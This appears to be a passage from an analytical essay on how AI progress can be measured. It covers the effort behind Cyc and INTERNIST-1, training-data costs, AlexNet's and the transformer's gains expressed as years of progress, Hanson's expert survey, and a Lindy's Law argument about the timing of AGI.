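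Cyc was a much larger project. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about a million hand-written axioms after a person-century of work. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reported tens of millions of axioms after 2,000 person-years. The 2,000 is probably a rough estimate, since the paper also describes Cyc as a 50-person project that had lasted four decades, which gives the same number.

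In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu gives totals of 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. That is 15,000 rules per person-year, up from 10,000 in 1995. Lenat had expected a much bigger change. The hand-written axioms were supposed to reach a critical mass in the mid-1990s, after which Cyc would gather more knowledge by reading and machine learning. In 2023, however, people were still checking every axiom by hand.

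### Counting the effort behind a learned system

A language model also depends on a huge amount of human work. Most of the people who did it never worked on the model, and most of those who wrote the training text received nothing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people the minimum wage to write that text as fast as possible. Even this deliberately low estimate is 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model.

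Suppose a model learns from 10 trillion words and a fast writer produces 1,000 words an hour. Writing the text would take 10 billion hours, or 5 million person-years at 2,000 hours a year, which is 2,500 times the effort behind Cyc. But this is the work needed to replace the text, which nobody had to do. People wrote it to report news, argue with strangers or document software, and would have done so even if language models had never existed.

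We have to apply the same rule to both eras. If we count the people who wrote the web pages used to train a language model, we also have to count the people who wrote the medical articles used to build INTERNIST-1. Suppose each of its 500 profiles drew on 100 different articles, and each article took half a person-year of research. The articles would then add 25,000 person-years to the 15 that the builders reported. Counting every writer for the language model but only the programmers and doctors for INTERNIST-1 would greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

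Data labellers are closer to the project, but their effort is also hard to count. According to the newsletter Turing Post, 49,000 workers in 167 countries spent two years helping to build the first version of ImageNet. That is about 25 person-years if each worked for one hour, and 245 if each worked for ten. AlexNet's builders and hundreds of other teams used the labels for free. We could count all of the labelling work toward AlexNet, divide it among all the programs that used ImageNet, or leave it out. General tools such as compilers and graphics chips raise the same problem, and symbolic programs use general tools too.

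### Why effort is not achievement

Cyc reportedly took about 130 times as much effort to build as the 1982 version of INTERNIST-1. INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses in its published test, three fewer than the hospital's doctors. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and partly blames the secrecy of the company that built it. How much Cyc can do remains unclear, but the difference in effort doesn't imply that it is 130 times as capable as INTERNIST-1.

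Some effort produces nothing useful. The INTERNIST-1 team spent its first year on a program that reasoned from the causes of disease, then abandoned it because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Cyc had a general theorem prover meant to answer any question that its faster, specialised methods could not. Lenat and Marcus report that it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team eventually switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

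A good idea can also save a lot of effort. Cyc needed to know that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. Writing a rule for each pair would have taken around 100 million rules. Its builders instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Counting rules is therefore no better than counting person-years as a measure of progress. The company's experiments with larger teams also generally reduced total output.

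Later methods can make earlier effort less valuable. Lenat justified Cyc partly with a sentence, similar to the original Winograd schema, about police who arrested demonstrators because "they" feared violence. He argued that a program could work out who "they" were only if it already knew something about police and demonstrators, and that people would have to write such knowledge down. In 2019 a neural network resolved about 90% of such pronouns without hand-written rules. The effort spent on Cyc's million axioms was still a person-century, but one of the reasons for writing them no longer applied.

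Person-years are useful for deciding whether to build a system. Harry Pople, INTERNIST-1's computer scientist, designed a successor that needed much more detailed descriptions of how diseases develop. Miller reports that Jack Myers, the doctor who led the work on the knowledge base, said he had already put a person-decade into it and did not have a person-century left. That was a good reason to drop the plan, even if the new program might have diagnosed patients well.

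### AlexNet in years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts has a method for expressing a technical advance in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains it with an invented example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and because five years have passed, the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend:

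years ahead = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

Subtracting the elapsed time matters when records are rare. If nobody improves a record for a century and someone then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the result is zero years ahead. AI Impacts calls an advance substantial if it is at least ten years ahead and large if it is at least 100.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the method to the ImageNet contest, where the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and then to 16.4% with AlexNet in 2012. The first drop was 2.4 percentage points and the second was 9.4, which is 9.4/2.4 = 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since only one year had passed, AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend.

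The answer depends on the scale used for error. Reducing an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%, although both are gains of one percentage point. A logarithmic scale accounts for this by treating every halving of the error as an equal step. The reciprocal, 1/error, gives even more weight to gains at low error rates.

| Measure | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of progress | Years ahead |
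|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AlexNet was therefore an unusually large advance by every measure, but below the ten-year threshold. The exact figures are much less reliable, because they all depend on the single interval from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet's gain equals 3.9 years of progress, but it would equal 2.5 years if the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower, and 7.4 years if it had been one point higher. A one-point difference could easily have come from the test, because the organisers replaced almost a third of the categories between the 2010 and 2011 contests.

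A "year of progress" also gets larger as a field speeds up, so "five years of progress" in a slow field may be a smaller improvement than one year in a fast field. The 2013 winner reduced the error by another 4.7 points, which is two years of progress at the rate before AlexNet but only 0.8 years at the average rate from 2010 to 2012. AI Impacts usually waits for two fast steps in a row before it accepts a new trend, which is a sensible rule but not the only possible one.

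AI Impacts' method is of little use for the symbolic era because it requires at least two earlier results on the same measure to establish a rate. Chess ratings would meet that condition, but Harpy's 5% error rate does not, because nobody had run a series of earlier programs on the same test.

### Was the transformer worth two years?

Researchers have also expressed the value of the transformer in years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. It also compares 103 transformers with 127 other language models and estimates that a transformer needs 7.2 times less computation to predict text as well as the others, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 45.7.

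To convert 7.2 into years, we need the rate at which methods improve. The 2024 estimate is that the computation needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months. A 7.2-fold gain is about 2.8 halvings, and 2.8 × 8.4 months is about two years. The paper's figure of "nearly two years" comes from multiplying the transformer's share of the total gain, about 20%, by nine years.

Both the size of the gain and the rate are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement in methods at two- to sixfold a year. As for the size, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer saved a factor of about 77 at the amounts of computation used in 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. These combinations give the following number of years:

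| Transformer's gain | If methods improve twofold a year | If computation needed halves every 8.4 months | If methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 77 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 352 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

The transformer's gain was equivalent to between one and eight and a half years of progress. This range understates the uncertainty, because the larger gains are extrapolated from small networks. The estimate also depends on how researchers test the models, since transformers may do better on long passages than on short ones.

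This calculation also uses a different baseline from AI Impacts' method, which compares AlexNet's gain with progress before AlexNet. Here, the transformer's gain is compared with an average that includes the transformer. Leaving it out changes the result only from 1.8 years to 2.2 if its gain was 7.2-fold, but matters much more if its gain was 352-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, so in that case everything except the transformer contributed a factor of only about 9.5. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer was then worth 2.6 times as much as all the other improvements combined. Describing its gain as "nearly two years" of progress suggests an ordinary advance that came a little early, but that is only one reading of the evidence.

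### Hanson's survey

The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, tried to measure progress against its destination. In 2012 he began asking researchers with about 20 years in a field how far it had come in that time, compared with how far it had to go to reach human ability. Hanson, who had worked in AI himself, guessed 5% to 10% for the areas he knew best. By 2017 he had asked about 15 people. Some of their answers were:

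| Researcher | Year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | Steady |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Language | 20% | – |
| Boi Faltings | 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
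| Francesca Rossi | 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | Speeding up |
| Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had succeeded. For example, computer vision made great progress after 2012 if the field means labelling photographs, but Roberts wanted a program to recover the shape and position of every object.

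The percentages are hard to interpret because nobody defined the distance. Faltings said programs for constraint satisfaction, which includes problems like arranging a guest list under several conditions, had passed people 20 years earlier. Kautz said they had matched people then and had since become superhuman. Rossi, who works in almost the same field, said it had covered only 10% of the distance. They may have had different goals in mind, such as solving problems already written in a formal language or translating messy real problems into that language. Peter Norvig of Google gave no percentage for speech recognition and translation, but said they had gone from unusable to usable, which is more informative than a number.

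Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a date from each answer. If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years. For an answer given in 2012, 20 of those years had passed, and another eight passed before 2020, leaving 372. The median estimate was also 372 years from 2020, which put human-level AI in 2392.

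A larger survey in 2016 gave a very different result. It asked machine-learning researchers how far their field had come since they joined it. The median of 107 answers implied human-level AI in 2056, or 36 years after 2020. Answers from eight people with at least 20 years in their field implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. Two-thirds of respondents said progress was speeding up. If they were right, newcomers had seen only the faster period, and extrapolating from it in a straight line would give a much earlier date for human-level AI. AI Impacts adds that less experienced people may overrate recent progress.

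### Can the line stay straight for centuries?

The strongest reason to doubt the year 2392 is that the computing power available to researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's survey. If "at current rates" means that this growth continues, computing power would multiply by about 10⁵⁶ over the 372 years, which contain 18.6 periods of 20 years. Nobody could build anything close to that on Earth, and evolution produced human intelligence with far less.

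If the forecast is absurd, one of its assumptions must be wrong, most likely the assumption that equal shares of the distance take equal amounts of time. Suppose instead that the share covered is proportional to computing power, which doubles every two years. A field would have covered 0.1% of the distance with 20 years to go, 3% with ten years to go and 50% with two. An expert who reported 3% would be right about the progress so far, but a linear extrapolation from that answer would overestimate the remaining time by centuries.

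This objection doesn't establish when human-level AI will arrive, because researchers may lack an essential idea, in which case faster machines may help very little. But researchers don't find such ideas at a constant rate either, so the need for them is no reason to extrapolate progress in a straight line.

Language gives the clearest test of the survey so far. At a constant pace, Cardie's estimate of 20% in 2013 would reach 33% by 2026, and Kautz's 10% in 2016 would reach 15%. Yet in the 2025 translation contest, human translations missed the winning group in 9 of 15 language pairs. The same general-purpose models can also read hospital cases as doctors write them and answer questions about them. These abilities are very hard to describe as a third of the way to human ability, let alone 15%. Kautz had noticed the pace picking up, so the estimate of past progress may have been reasonable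 even though projecting it forward at a constant pace failed.

Constraint satisfaction also turned out as Faltings and Kautz described. Programs were already at least as good as people, and later solvers were far better than those programs.

Other answers are harder to check because researchers found a way around the original goal instead of reaching it. In 1992, knowledge representation mostly meant writing facts in a form that a program could reason with, as Cyc's builders did. Language models hold far more knowledge than Cyc, but not as statements that a person can inspect. Shanahan's field has come much further than a straight line from 10% would suggest if the goal was a program that knows things, but it has made much less progress if the goal was an explicit and reliable record of what the program knows. Hanson's rule about old definitions prevents people from choosing an easier goal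 afterwards, but it can also hide progress made in a way that nobody expected.

Husfeldt's low figure for explanations may have held up better. A current model can explain a diagnosis fluently, but its explanation may not match the calculation that produced the diagnosis. MYCIN could show the rules it had used. Testing Dollar's figure for grasping requires real objects, and success at translation is not evidence for or against it.

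### How far back would a new approach branch off?

Some researchers who expect slower progress think large language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. They conclude that AGI requires a new approach and so must be a long way off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion.

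Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back AGI would split off from today's models. Multilayer neural networks date from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010, transformers from 2017, training chatbots on human feedback from 2022, and step-by-step reasoning from 2024. Yann LeCun, for example, expects AGI to use deep learning but not language models, which puts the split between 2010 and 2017.

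To turn these dates into a forecast, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a period which has lasted *t* years so far will probably last about as long again. A common version gives the chance of waiting more than another *x* years as

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 50% chance of waiting more than nine years for an equally important idea. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that the idea arrives sooner. For an advance as big as deep learning, there is a 50% chance of waiting more than 16 years and a 25% chance that it arrives within about five. These dates overlap with the dates predicted by people who think language models are enough.

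This is a good answer to anyone who moves directly from "we need a new approach" to "we have plenty of time". It is a weak forecast, though, because each estimate comes from a single interval, like AlexNet's years of progress. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer network on Alexander's list, the same rule would have given an even chance of another landmark by 1985. The next one on the list came in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so it doesn't refute the rule. But the rule gives little guidance because it is compatible with almost any outcome.

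The result also depends heavily on how big an advance AGI needs. Someone who thinks it requires an idea as important as the multilayer network would get a median wait of 59 years and a 25% chance within about 20 years. Lindy's Law gives no way to choose the right landmark, and most of the disagreement between the two sides is about that choice. AGI might also need several new ideas, in which case the wait for the first is only part of the total.

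AI methods can also merge, so their history does not always branch like a family tree. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with formal reasoning like Cyc's. Such a system would descend from both the transformer of 2017 and the logic programs of the 1950s, so it would have no single branching point. AlphaGeometry already joined a language model to a symbolic engine, and models that check their proofs with Lean do something similar. A combination of existing methods might take less time to discover than a completely new method, however old its parts are.

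An idea can also take years to develop after it is discovered. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it. Alexander thinks the next approach would spread faster, because most of those five years were spent building larger models, and companies now have the computers to do that. This is plausible for a method that runs well on today's chips and learns from existing data. The neural network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1989 had neither advantage, and 23 years passed before a larger network of a similar design won the ImageNet contest.
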